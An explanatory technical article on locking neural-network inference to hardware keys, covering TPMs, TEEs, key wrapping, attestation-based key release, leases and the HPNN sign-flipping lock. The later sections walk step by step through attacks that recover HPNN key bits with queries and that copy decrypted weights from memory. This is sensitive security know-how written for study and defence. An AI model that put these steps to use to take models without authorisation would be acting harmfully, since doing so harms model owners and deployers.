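# Hardware keys as gates on neural network inference: mechanisms, attacks and deployer control

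## What does it mean to gate a neural network with a hardware key?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers learned from data. Anyone who has the weights can normally run the network with ordinary software. With a hardware-key gate, the network gives correct answers only on a machine that has, or can obtain, a cryptographic key held in protected hardware. The key holder is whoever decides when a machine may use the key.

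Most research on such gates is about protecting a model as its maker's property. A company that has spent heavily on training a model wants to put it on a customer's phone or a rented server without giving it away. An organisation that deploys someone else's model could use the same gates for its own purposes, such as keeping the model off machines the organisation has not approved. The evidence supporting that use comes largely from research on protecting makers' property.

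### Three neurons and a file

Take a network with two inputs and three neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, and the two neurons in the middle replace a negative total with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

The six weights are 2, −1, −1, 4, 3 and −2. For the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, the middle neurons give 5 and 1, and the last neuron gives 3·5 − 2·1 = 13. Computing an output from an input in this way is called a forward pass, and inference means running forward passes on new inputs. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

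The six numbers are stored in a file, and nothing in the file ties it to a particular machine, so a copy gives 13 on any machine. Licence terms don't stop a copy from working. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) cites the leak of a model from Meta's LLaMA family, whose weights Meta had offered only to people who accepted its conditions.

A secret key is a string of bits that an attacker cannot predict. A publicly known encryption algorithm uses the key to turn the weight file into bytes that look random, and the same key turns them back into weights. The protection depends on how many keys an attacker would have to try. A random 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to search, but a poor key can have very few. Clifford and colleagues derived one candidate key from the number of clock cycles a graphics processor (GPU) needs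 for a run of additions. That key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and two different Nvidia cards with the same underlying chip produced the same one.

The key also has to live somewhere. If it sits next to the weights, whoever copies one copies the other.

### Hardware that can hold a key

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip, usually wired to a device's main processor by a slow serial link. It stores keys and performs a fixed set of cryptographic operations with them, so the processor receives the result of an operation and never the key. Such a chip can protect the key to a neural network, but it has too little memory to hold the network itself. NXP's leaflet for the *EdgeLock SE050* lists up to 50 kB of protected memory and a link of at most 3.4 megabits a second. A language model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each fills 14 GB, which would take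 about nine hours to send over that link. The operations are also slow. *Usable Security for an IoT OS* (2022) tested a Microchip secure element with 16 key slots and found that an extra software layer added under 40 microseconds to encryption, four orders of magnitude less than the operation itself took, which implies that a single encryption took some tenths of a second.

"Hardware security module" (HSM) is the broader term. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, applies it to any physical device that safeguards keys and does cryptographic processing, and adds that many HSMs have circuits to speed up that processing. In everyday use, the term usually means a card or appliance in a server room. This device serves keys to many machines but does only cryptography.

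NIST treats the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) as a special type of HSM that protects small amounts of data, such as passwords and keys. Unlike other HSMs, it is tied to how a computer starts. Each piece of start-up software computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the next piece before handing over control, and the TPM accumulates the digests in its registers. It can then "seal" a key, which Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* describes as disclosing the key only to authorised software. A TPM's routine work is light. *simTPM* (2019) lists the most frequent commands as making keys, sealing and unsealing data, updating or reading the registers, producing random bytes and hashing. A TPM may be a separate chip, a part of the processor, or pure software. The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) warns that software TPMs can lack any connection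 to protected hardware, so a machine's report that it has a TPM does not prove that its keys are in a chip.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), by contrast, is a region of a full-sized processor whose memory the rest of the machine is meant to be unable to read or change. It can store the weights themselves and run any program on them. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what software it has loaded, which a remote key holder can check before sending a key. Programs in a TEE run at close to the processor's normal speed. In *Keys in the Clouds* (2018), a TEE on a desktop chip made roughly 6,000 digital signatures a second. For language models, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses under 10% on ordinary processors and of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance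 on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reduced the loss to about 1–3% on newer hardware, although untuned standard serving software lost 30–40%. They measured how much the isolation slowed inference and assumed that it was secure. Each of their GPUs had 183 GB of usable memory, more than three million times what the NXP chip has. Small devices have less memory for TEEs. The tests in *Amulet* (2025) left out running a Transformer, the design behind language models, wholly inside the TEE because it needed more memory than the device's TEE had.

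A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences specific to one chip, such as which way each memory cell tips when power comes on, instead of storing the key. The main difficulty is noise, which Karimian (2026) describes in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*. Temperature, voltage and age flip some of the bits, but decryption needs every bit to be right. If each of 256 bits had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a complete reading would be correct only about 8% of the time. Designers therefore store "helper data" for an error-correcting code, and the time to produce a key depends on repeated measurement and correction as much as on the circuit. A PUF only supplies the key, so another component has to do the decrypting.

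### Three places to put the gate

A decryption gate acts before the network runs. The file holds encrypted weights, and the hardware either releases the key or uses it to decrypt them when the machine loads the model. The forward pass then runs on the decrypted weights because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the multiplications need direct access to them. They judged that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was not yet fast enough for AI inference at scale. The decrypted weights are therefore in either normal memory or a TEE while the model is in use.

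An arithmetic gate puts the key into the calculation. Suppose the file gives the first neuron's weights as −2 and 1, and the hardware flips the sign of that neuron's total whenever a certain key bit is 1. With the right bit the network still answers 13, but with the wrong bit the total is −5, which becomes zero, and the network answers −2. The attacker can read every weight in the file and still get wrong answers. The Hardware Protected Neural Network, a design of this type summarised by Clifford and colleagues, trains the network to depend on the key.

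In a per-pass gate, a trusted chip or TEE does part of the computation for every input. For example, it alone might hold the last neuron's weights, 3 and −2, receive the values 5 and 1, and return 13. The rest of the machine never holds the complete network. *Amulet* is an example of this approach, with a GPU doing the bulk multiplications and a TEE taking part in each inference. Every forward pass requires a round trip to the trusted part, and a language model makes a forward pass for each token it generates.

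### Why a check is weaker than a gate

Many products that sound like gates are checks. The program tests whether the chip has the key and runs the network only if it does. The weights are in memory in plain form either way. Whoever controls the software can delete the test, or alter it so that every answer counts as valid, and the network still gives 13. Clifford and colleagues describe a common practice in which conventional software compares a hardware fingerprint with an expected value. This has the same weakness unless something else stops people from modifying the program. Karimian makes the same point about fingerprint and face readers, where "decision overriding" at the last step cancels the security of all the earlier steps.

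A gate withholds something the computation needs. Circuit designers have a precise version of the idea for chips that work only with the right key, and it carries over to networks. Write F(x) for the original function and F_L(x, K) for the locked one. In Karimian's formulation, the correct key K* must satisfy

F_L(x, K*) = F(x) for every input x,

while a wrong key K′ must give F_L(x, K′) ≠ F(x) on a large or security-critical part of the inputs. A check can meet both conditions on paper, since it returns nothing useful for a wrong key. It fails because F is sitting whole inside F_L, and an attacker who cuts away the wrapper has it. A practical test is to imagine every comparison gone from the program and ask whether the machine could still compute 13 from what it holds.

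A TPM can be used for either a check or a gate. The NSA calls it "an observer by design", with no active role in enforcement. A program that reads the TPM's record of how the machine started and then decides whether to proceed is performing a check. Disk encryption on Windows uses the TPM as part of a gate. The chip reveals the disk key only when both its own identity and the recorded state of the machine match, and the data on the disk is unreadable without that key.

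Soft locking, as Clifford and colleagues call it, falls between the two, since the network still runs on the wrong hardware but more slowly or less accurately. Their hard locking aims to leave the network with no useful accuracy on the wrong hardware. They state that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own against a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access. An attacker may also recover the missing information by relearning a flipped sign from data, or by copying the plain weights after a legitimate decryption.

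### The parties, and who distrusts whom

Gating a network involves four parties. The model maker trained the network and usually owns it. The deployer puts it to use, often without having made it. The machine operator runs the computer, which may belong to a cloud company. The user sends inputs and reads answers. One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, a hospital that runs a purchased diagnostic model on its own servers is both deployer and operator.

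Pattern Labs and Anthropic work with a shorter list (model owner, user, service provider) and assume that each treats the others as possible attackers, which is a sensible starting point here too. The maker worries that an operator will copy the weights. The user worries that the operator will read the inputs. Asad and Grunseid note that without a TEE, a sufficiently privileged party on the machine can read both inputs and weights in plain text. A deployer might worry that an employee will take the model home, or that a maker who holds the key will stop releasing it. Clifford and colleagues come close to the deployer's interest with an untested scenario in which a diagnostic model is locked to a particular MRI scanner, so that it runs only on approved and calibrated equipment.

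### Attacker powers and security goals

A gate's effect depends on what the attacker can do and which security goal is at stake. Confidentiality means the weights, inputs and outputs stay secret. Integrity means the intended network runs unaltered. Authorised use means correct inference happens only where the key holder allows it. Availability means legitimate users can run the model when they need it.

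| Attacker's power | What the attacker can do | Goals under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Has the stored file only | Copy the encrypted or locked weights, guess at keys, keep the copy for later | Confidentiality, authorised use |
| Also has labelled data (inputs with known right answers) | Retrain a copied network until it works without the key, a form of lock removal | Authorised use |
| Controls the host software | Edit programs, read ordinary memory, send requests to the chip, switch the service off | All four |
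| Has physical access to authorised hardware | Probe wires, measure power use, induce faults, take or destroy the chip | All four, with the secrecy of the key first |
| Can only query | Collect answers and train an imitation on them (functional extraction), or flood the service | Confidentiality of what the network has learned, authorised use, availability |

Published security claims usually assume one or two of the attackers in these rows. Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but not the authorised hardware, and they exclude physical access to that hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE. A design that is secure under the first assumption may fail immediately under the second. Even the attacker who looks weakest can be a threat, since a thief can store encrypted weights for years and wait for the key to leak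 or the cipher to be broken.

A gate itself puts availability at risk, because a dead chip or a lost key locks out the rightful user as well as a thief. NSA recommended several uses of the TPM instead of requiring them because some could make devices unacceptably unavailable for certain missions.

An attacker can also combine powers. Karimian describes an attack on locked circuits in which the attacker has the locked design and can query a working chip. The attacker finds an input for which two candidate keys give different outputs, runs it on the working chip, and discards every key that doesn't match the chip's output. For the one-bit arithmetic gate above, one query is enough, since an output of 13 for the input (3, 1) reveals the bit. Real keys are much longer, but each query can eliminate many wrong keys, so Karimian rejects key length as a measure of a locked circuit's security.

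## How does a chip unlock encrypted weights?

The hard part of a decryption gate is getting the key only to the right machine. Designers therefore encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second one kept in protected hardware.

### Key wrapping

Call the weights W, the model key Kₘ and the device key K_d. Write E(K, X) for the encryption of X under the key K. The model maker prepares two files:

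C = E(Kₘ, W)

w = E(K_d, Kₘ)

C is the encrypted weight file, and w is the model key Kₘ in encrypted, or "wrapped", form. Both can be stored on an ordinary disk, because an attacker who copies them still lacks K_d, which never leaves the chip. To load the model, the machine's software sends w to the chip. The chip decrypts w with K_d and returns Kₘ, which the main processor uses to decrypt C. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement by its standard name, envelope encryption, and call Kₘ the data encryption key and K_d the key encryption key.

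Only the key has to pass through the small security chip, whose connection is slow. At 1 MB/s, sending 8 GB of weights would take about 2.2 hours, but sending a 32-byte key takes 32 microseconds. Even if the chip takes a few tenths of a second to decrypt the key, the model takes hardly any longer to load.

Wrapping also makes the model easier to distribute. The device key can be a pair, with a public half that anyone can use to encrypt and a private half that stays inside the chip and decrypts. The maker can then prepare a wrapped key for a chip without first sharing a secret with it. With 2048-bit RSA, a common public-key method, each wrapped key takes 256 bytes. A thousand devices need one 8 GB file and 256 kB of wrapped keys, instead of 8 TB of separately encrypted copies.

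But all thousand devices end up with the same Kₘ, so if one of them leaks it, anyone with a copy of C can read the weights. The maker can encrypt the model again under a new key, but the old copies of C stay readable.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds key wrapping to Safetensors, one of the most popular file formats for language models. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists the name, shape and position of each weight matrix, and the weights come after it. CryptoTensors encrypts each matrix under its own random key and wraps all these keys with one master key. The wrapped keys go in the header, protected by a digital signature that exposes tampering. Because the header stays readable and each encrypted matrix is the same size as the original, software can still load one matrix at a time. If the whole file were encrypted, software would have to decrypt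 all of it before using any part.

The header also contains the conditions for using the model. The loading program evaluates some of them on the user's machine, which is only a check. A remote key broker, a server that hands out keys, evaluates the others before it releases the master key, so that part is a gate. However, CryptoTensors does all its encryption in software, and an authorised user needs only a Python environment to decrypt the model. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but no keys, so their threat model does not cover an authorised user who wants to pass the model on. Stopping such a user requires protected hardware on the user's own machine.

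### Unlocking a few layers with a TPM

Bang and Lee, in *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (2025), tied a model to one small device. They encrypt only the layers that would reveal the most if exposed, usually the classifier head (the final layer, which picks a category) and a block near it. Their packaging step removes those layers from the model file and puts each in its own encrypted file. An authentication tag, a short value computed with the key, shows whether anyone has altered the contents. The device's TPM holds the key, which cannot be exported.

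At load time the program opens a session with the TPM. The key's policy can also allow its use only after an approved start-up. The program then decrypts one layer at a time into a temporary buffer, copies the result into the network and overwrites the buffer. Inference runs in standard software on the ordinary processor.

The prototype protected two layers of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4. Decrypting the head took 3.3 milliseconds, and copying it into place and wiping the buffer took another 1.8. The first load took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and later inferences stayed at 100. Setting up the TPM session alone took 31.6 milliseconds, which is more than the total increase of 27, and Bang and Lee do not explain the difference.

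These times might not carry over to a separate security chip, because the prototype's TPM was a program running in the protected mode of the Pi's own processor, with no slow link to cross. Bang and Lee describe the TPM as either releasing the key or using it to decrypt the layers itself. On a separate chip, the second option would be much slower. ResNet-18's standard head, which sorts images into 1,000 categories, has about 513,000 weights, or 2 MB at four bytes each. Passing them through a chip at 1 MB/s would take two seconds, compared with microseconds for a wrapped key.

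Inference time holds steady at 100 milliseconds. Decrypting two layers for every inference would add roughly 10 milliseconds, so the program evidently leaves the decrypted layers in ordinary memory after loading. Bang and Lee assume an attacker with root privileges (full administrative control of the operating system) who can read that memory, and they acknowledge that this exposes the decrypted weights. The design therefore stops a copied file from working on another device, but it doesn't stop the authorised device's administrator from making a usable copy.

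They also argue, without testing it, that the model won't run on other devices because those devices lack the key and decryption would fail. They did not test whether an attacker could rebuild the missing layers from the unencrypted ones, for instance by retraining the head on labelled data.

### Decrypting beside the accelerator

Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, tried to keep decrypted weights from the administrator as well. On many phones and small devices, the main processor shares its memory with the accelerator that runs neural networks. Naskar demonstrated the danger on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar devices. A program with root privileges located three loaded networks in memory and copied every weight, byte for byte, without exploiting a software flaw.

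Tessera is a design for a chip that would decrypt weights only on their way into the accelerator. It has three layers of keys:

1. The manufacturer gives each device an RSA key pair and burns the private key into the chip, where only a small secure processor can use it.
2. The developer encrypts each model with its own random 256-bit AES key. The developer then wraps that key with the device's public key, together with a fingerprint of the application that may use the model.
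3. At load time the secure processor unwraps the model key and verifies that the application matches the fingerprint. It then writes the key into the registers of a decryption engine between the memory and the accelerator.

The model key never enters shared memory, and neither do the decrypted weights. The engine works on 64 bytes at a time. For the encrypted bytes C at memory address P, it recovers the weights M as

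M = C ⊕ AES(Kₘ, N ‖ ⌊P/64⌋)

Here N is a number fixed for the model, ‖ joins two strings of bits, and ⊕ (exclusive or) flips the bits of C where the matching bit of the AES output is 1. The AES output, or pad, depends on the address and not on the data, so the engine can compute it while the data is still coming from memory.

The pad has to depend on the address, so that different pieces of the weights get different pads. If the engine used the same pad S everywhere, two encrypted pieces would be C₁ = M₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ S. An attacker could XOR them to cancel the pad and get C₁ ⊕ C₂ = M₁ ⊕ M₂. Many networks contain long runs of zero weights, and where M₁ is all zeros, the result is M₂, unencrypted.

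The published formula leaves two problems unsolved. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte piece needs four different pads, but the formula gives only one. The pad also depends on the physical address, but the developer encrypts the file before it reaches the device. The device would have to load the weights at addresses fixed in advance or re-encrypt them on arrival, and Naskar describes neither step.

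Nobody has built the chip, so its 1.6% overhead is a projection. Naskar timed software encryption and memory access on three existing machines. On the Xavier, computing a pad took 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 43.2. On an Intel laptop processor, the times were 4.2 and 71.6 nanoseconds. The pad was ready before the data on all three machines, so only the final bit-flipping adds delay, about two clock cycles for every 128. Naskar calls the resulting speeds idealised upper bounds because the model leaves out contention and finer details of memory scheduling.

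The comparison with simpler designs is more reliable because the differences are larger. An engine that waited for the data before decrypting would cut the Xavier's memory speed to 72% of normal. Existing systems that encrypt memory in 4,096-byte pages would, by Naskar's calculation, fetch 32 times as much data as needed for a 128-byte piece of a network. Running the model in reserved protected memory avoids the extra fetching, but reserving 2 GB on an 8 GB phone leaves only 6 GB for the system and all other applications.

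Tessera hides the weights but doesn't detect changes to them, so an attacker could tamper with the encrypted weights. Flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of M, and the design has no equivalent of Bang and Lee's authentication tag. Naskar calls this the most urgent gap to close before production.

### Releasing a key over a network

In a data centre the key encryption key is usually in a key management service, a server that may be far from the machine running the model. The service unwraps the model key only for a machine that can prove what it is. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the preparation. The model provider builds and signs a software image, encrypts the model, and gives the service the keys and a policy for releasing them. The operator starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole virtual computer. The exchange then has four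 steps:

1. The key service sends a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The software in the TEE creates a fresh key pair. The hardware signs a report that contains the challenge, the new public key and a measurement (a digest of the loaded software).
3. The key service traces the signature back to the hardware maker's certificates, confirms that they are still valid, and compares the measurement with the policy.
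4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the TEE that created the pair can decrypt the reply.

Each part of the report blocks a different attack. If an operator records a valid report and sends it again next month, the challenge will be out of date. If an operator modifies the serving software to write the weights to disk, the measurement will change. Forwarding a genuine report from an approved machine to get the key for another machine also fails, because only the approved machine can read the reply. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must "fail closed", meaning that it releases no key if there is any mismatch. It also requires the system to log every key release without recording the prompts, the weights or the keys.

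The weights still have to reach the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two routes for GPUs with their own TEE. In one, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. In the other, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. The unencrypted weights then exist on both processors, so the key holder needs evidence about both.

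A key service also lets an attacker decrypt the weights by gaining permission under its policy, without stealing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model owner who keeps both the encrypted weights and the key service in one cloud account. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login can edit the policy, grant themselves decryption rights and read the model without touching a TEE. Running the service on the owner's own machine prevents this attack, but the owner then has to build a secure key service and verify attestations correctly, which is difficult. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key exists only there, although some TEEs have no persistent storage for it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not protect against. The choice of who writes the policy therefore matters as much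 as the cryptography.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open format for these policies, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a software kit and a public test suite. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key service must know in advance which manifest applies, because otherwise a machine could submit its own manifest with valid signatures and looser conditions.

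OPAQUE designed the format for model makers. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Help Net Security that it "protects the model from the customer." An organisation that fine-tunes an open model on its own records is also a model maker and could set conditions for its version. The format would therefore be useful to some deployers, but OPAQUE has published no trial of this use.

Siddique gives a small demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A program first presented an approved measurement, and the key service released the key. The program then presented the measurement of a modified serving program, and the service refused because that measurement was not on the approved list. The demonstration ran entirely in software, with attestation evidence made up by the program and a placeholder key that unlocked nothing.

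The 91 public tests have a similar scope. They are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, and cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. All use invented certificate roots instead of the hardware makers' real ones, and none verifies the cryptography of GPU evidence. A full pass shows that the reference code makes the decisions the specification requires, but not that it would accept a genuine report from a real GPU or reject a forged one. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification.

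OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If so, the protocol works with evidence from real chips, which the public tests don't show. But this result is self-reported, and success between cooperating machines is little indication of how well the system would resist an operator trying to cheat it. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That helps others confirm that a published build matches its source code, but the source code could still contain mistakes.

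Real hardware would leave two further weaknesses. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce signatures that the key service can't distinguish from the chip's own, and researchers have extracted such keys from real processors. A measurement also identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If the approved serving software has a function that exports the weights, that function is still present when the software runs inside the TEE.

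### What confidential inference costs

NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, published its own measurements in 2026. It ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight language model, on a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off. The table shows how much confidential mode reduced throughput per GPU when the model wrote 1,024-token answers.

| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
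|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

In its summary, NVIDIA reports performance in confidential mode of up to 98% of normal. The worst result in the table is 92.5%, and at that level an operator would need about 8% more GPUs to serve the same load. For most organisations, that is a modest expense for keeping a valuable model encrypted everywhere outside the TEE.

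The overhead comes mainly from sending work to the GPU securely and encrypting the data passed between it and the main processor. Part of this overhead is fixed, so it is proportionally smaller for larger pieces of work. This may be why long prompts lost less at most loads, although the losses with short prompts do not follow a simple pattern.

The performance loss also depends on software. NVIDIA's test included recent changes to SGLang, a program for serving language models, and to FlashInfer, a library that SGLang uses. One change keeps the GPU from waiting while the main processor reads back each new token. Asad and Grunseid's losses of 30–40% with untuned software suggest that an operator without such changes could lose much more performance than NVIDIA did.

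### One permission, millions of forward passes

NVIDIA's figures are for a server that already has its key. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. The key holder therefore decides only whether the server can load the model, and each inference then runs without further approval. At 50 tokens a second for a single user, the server makes more than four million forward passes a day.

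The same is true of the designs for small devices. Bang and Lee's program uses the TPM when it loads the layers but not afterwards. Tessera's engine decrypts weights again for every forward pass, because the accelerator's memory holds only a small part of the network at once. But the secure processor verifies the application only when it supplies the key, so the repeated decryptions involve no new check.

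After start-up, the operator's contract may end, the key holder may discover a flaw in the approved software, or an attacker may break into the running server. Attestation does not detect the break-in. Galanou, Fetzer and Kapitza (2025) point out that attestation for confidential virtual machines covers only the state at start-up, and they propose a system that produces evidence at different stages of the machine's life.

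A lease limits how long one permission lasts. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key. The key holder revokes access by refusing the next renewal. A machine with a one-hour lease can keep running for up to an hour after the key holder decides to revoke access, and for half an hour on average if the decision comes at a random moment. A five-minute lease cuts the maximum to five minutes but requires 288 renewals a day instead of 24.

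Short leases make running the model depend on the key holder's server. With five-minute leases, a five-minute outage stops every machine that uses the model, including authorized ones. Short leases also conflict with a precaution that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models: keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. A key service that must renew leases every few minutes can't stay offline for long, which gives an attacker more chances to reach it.

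A lease also relies on software, because a program inside the TEE has to detect that the lease has expired and stop. This is a check in the sense used earlier, and it works only because the TEE prevents the operator from editing the program. The clock also needs protection, since an operator who could slow it down could extend the lease. Siddique warns that the serving program needs a suitable source of time, and that marking a key as expired in Python does not prove that it has gone from memory. Even wiping the key is not enough if the decrypted weights are still in the GPU's memory.

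Renewal works best against changes that the key holder knows about, such as a withdrawn approval or a hardware certificate that its maker has revoked. It is much weaker against a hidden break-in. If a server only repeats its start-up measurements, it presents the same values after a break-in as before and still gets its renewal. Once an attacker has copied the model key or the decrypted weights to another machine, the lease has no effect on the copy.

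The shortest possible lease covers one inference. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a microcontroller, a very small processor of the kind found in sensors. A protected part of the chip requires a signed token for each run and counts the runs, so nobody can use a token twice. It also enforces a limit on the total number of runs, which the model provider sets to make it harder to copy the model by collecting its answers. The system added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to each inference. The percentage is low partly because an inference on this chip takes more than a second.

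Kiri and colleagues' method still decrypts the weights before the first run, and the decryption key plays no part in the network's calculations. Between runs, the protected part of the chip blocks the rest of the system from reading the weights. The limit on use therefore depends on the chip's memory isolation, and Kiri and colleagues don't analyze physical attacks.

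## How can a network's arithmetic depend on a key?

A decryption gate works only until the machine decrypts the weights, after which memory holds an ordinary network. With an arithmetic gate, the weights in memory stay wrong, and the hardware corrects for them during every forward pass. In some designs, the network is trained to respond only to inputs that carry a secret signal, while in others a TEE masks the numbers that an untrusted GPU works on. A simpler approach is to build the key into the sums the accelerator computes.

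Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed the original design of this kind, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020). A model maker could post such a network publicly, and only users whose chip contains the right key would get correct answers from it.

### Key bits as signs

HPNN attaches a key bit K to some of the neurons in the network's middle layers. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), give the formula for such a neuron:

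z = (−1)ᴷ (w·x + b)

h = max(0, z)

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and b is a constant that the network learns along with the weights. The chip multiplies the total by (−1)ᴷ, which flips its sign when the key bit K is 1 and leaves it unchanged when K is 0. The second line is the ReLU function, which replaces a negative total with zero.

Suppose both inputs are 1, b is 0, and the file gives the weights as −0.8 and 0.3, so the total is −0.5. With the correct key bit, which is 1, the chip flips the sign to get 0.5, and the ReLU passes it unchanged. With the wrong bit, the total stays at −0.5, and the ReLU turns it into 0. For some other inputs, the wrong bit means the neuron outputs a positive value where it should output zero.

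Chakraborty and colleagues choose the key before training, and the training procedure uses the same signs when it adjusts the weights. This seems to tie the weights closely to the key, but the formula allows a shortcut. Take any finished neuron with weights w and constant b, and multiply both by (−1)ᴷ before storing them. The chip then computes

(−1)ᴷ ((−1)ᴷ w·x + (−1)ᴷ b) = w·x + b

because the two flips cancel. Anyone can therefore lock a finished network under a new key by changing signs in the file. Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, criticise HPNN because the maker has to retrain every model for every user's key. The makers did train that way, but the formula doesn't require it. The shortcut would matter to a deployer, who usually receives a finished model and may be unable to retrain it. The deployer would still need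 accelerators with the sign-flipping circuits, and the published tests all concern networks that the researchers trained with the key.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy fell by between 73.22% and 80.17% without the right key, across several network designs and standard datasets. Two of the datasets were Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both have ten categories, so guessing is right 10% of the time, and a network that started at 90% accuracy and lost 80 points would do no better than guessing.

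They also let an attacker retrain the locked network, and they describe HPNN as robust against this. *Deep-Lock* (2020), which proposes a competing lock, quotes the figures for an attacker with 10% of the training data: 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues summarise the original robustness claim as saying that retraining from a random wrong key takes more computing than training a new network from scratch. If so, the stolen weights give a thief no head start, which helps protect the maker's investment. This is less reassuring for a deployer who wants to keep the model from running elsewhere, because the thief still ends up with a classifier that is right about four times in five.

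### Recovering the signs

An attacker who learns that the example neuron's bit is 1 can change −0.8 and 0.3 in the file to 0.8 and −0.3. The edited neuron gives 0.5 on any machine, so the attacker no longer needs the chip. HPNN's security therefore depends on how hard its key bits are to discover, and Li and colleagues found a way to discover them one at a time.

Their attacker has the locked weights and can send inputs to an authorised machine and see the scores it returns. The attacker cannot read the key and needs no training data. The method relies on the sharp corner in the ReLU function, where the total is exactly zero. For the example neuron it works like this:

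1. On a private copy of the network, the attacker looks for an input that makes the total zero. The input (3, 8) does, since −0.8·3 + 0.3·8 = 0. The key bit has no effect here, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing.
2. The attacker sends this input to the authorised machine, along with two close neighbours. The stored weights give a total of 0.08 for (2.9, 8) and −0.08 for (3.1, 8).
3. If the bit is 0, only the first neighbour gets past the ReLU and changes the network's output. If the bit is 1, only the second does.

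In a full network, the small step away from the corner must change this neuron's total but no other in the same layer. Li and colleagues find such a step by solving linear equations. They work layer by layer, because the signs in the early layers determine what the later ones receive.

Sometimes no suitable step exists, for instance when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. Li and colleagues then replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and train these numbers until their copy's outputs match the authorised machine's. This can produce mistakes, so they check each layer before moving on. If the signs are right, the corners of the next layer's neurons appear on the authorised machine where the copy predicts them. If the corners don't appear there, the researchers flip the least certain bits and try again.

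Li and colleagues ran 12 tests on one workstation with a single graphics card and recovered every key bit in each test. The table shows the shortest and longest key for each network.

| Network and task | Key bits | Accuracy with right key | Average accuracy with random wrong keys | Queries to find key | Time to find key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer network, handwritten digits | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 156 | 0.18 s |
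| | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 s |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 1,166 | 6.5 s |
| | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 17,296 | 4.3 min |
| | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 min |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 12,864 | 16 min |
| | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1.9 h |

On the smallest network, each additional key bit required exactly three queries, one for the corner and one for each neighbour. Lengthening the key from 32 to 128 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 2⁹⁶, but it added less than a fifth of a second to the attack. The larger networks needed more queries per bit, mostly for verification, although 1.9 hours is still a short time for an attack on a valuable model.

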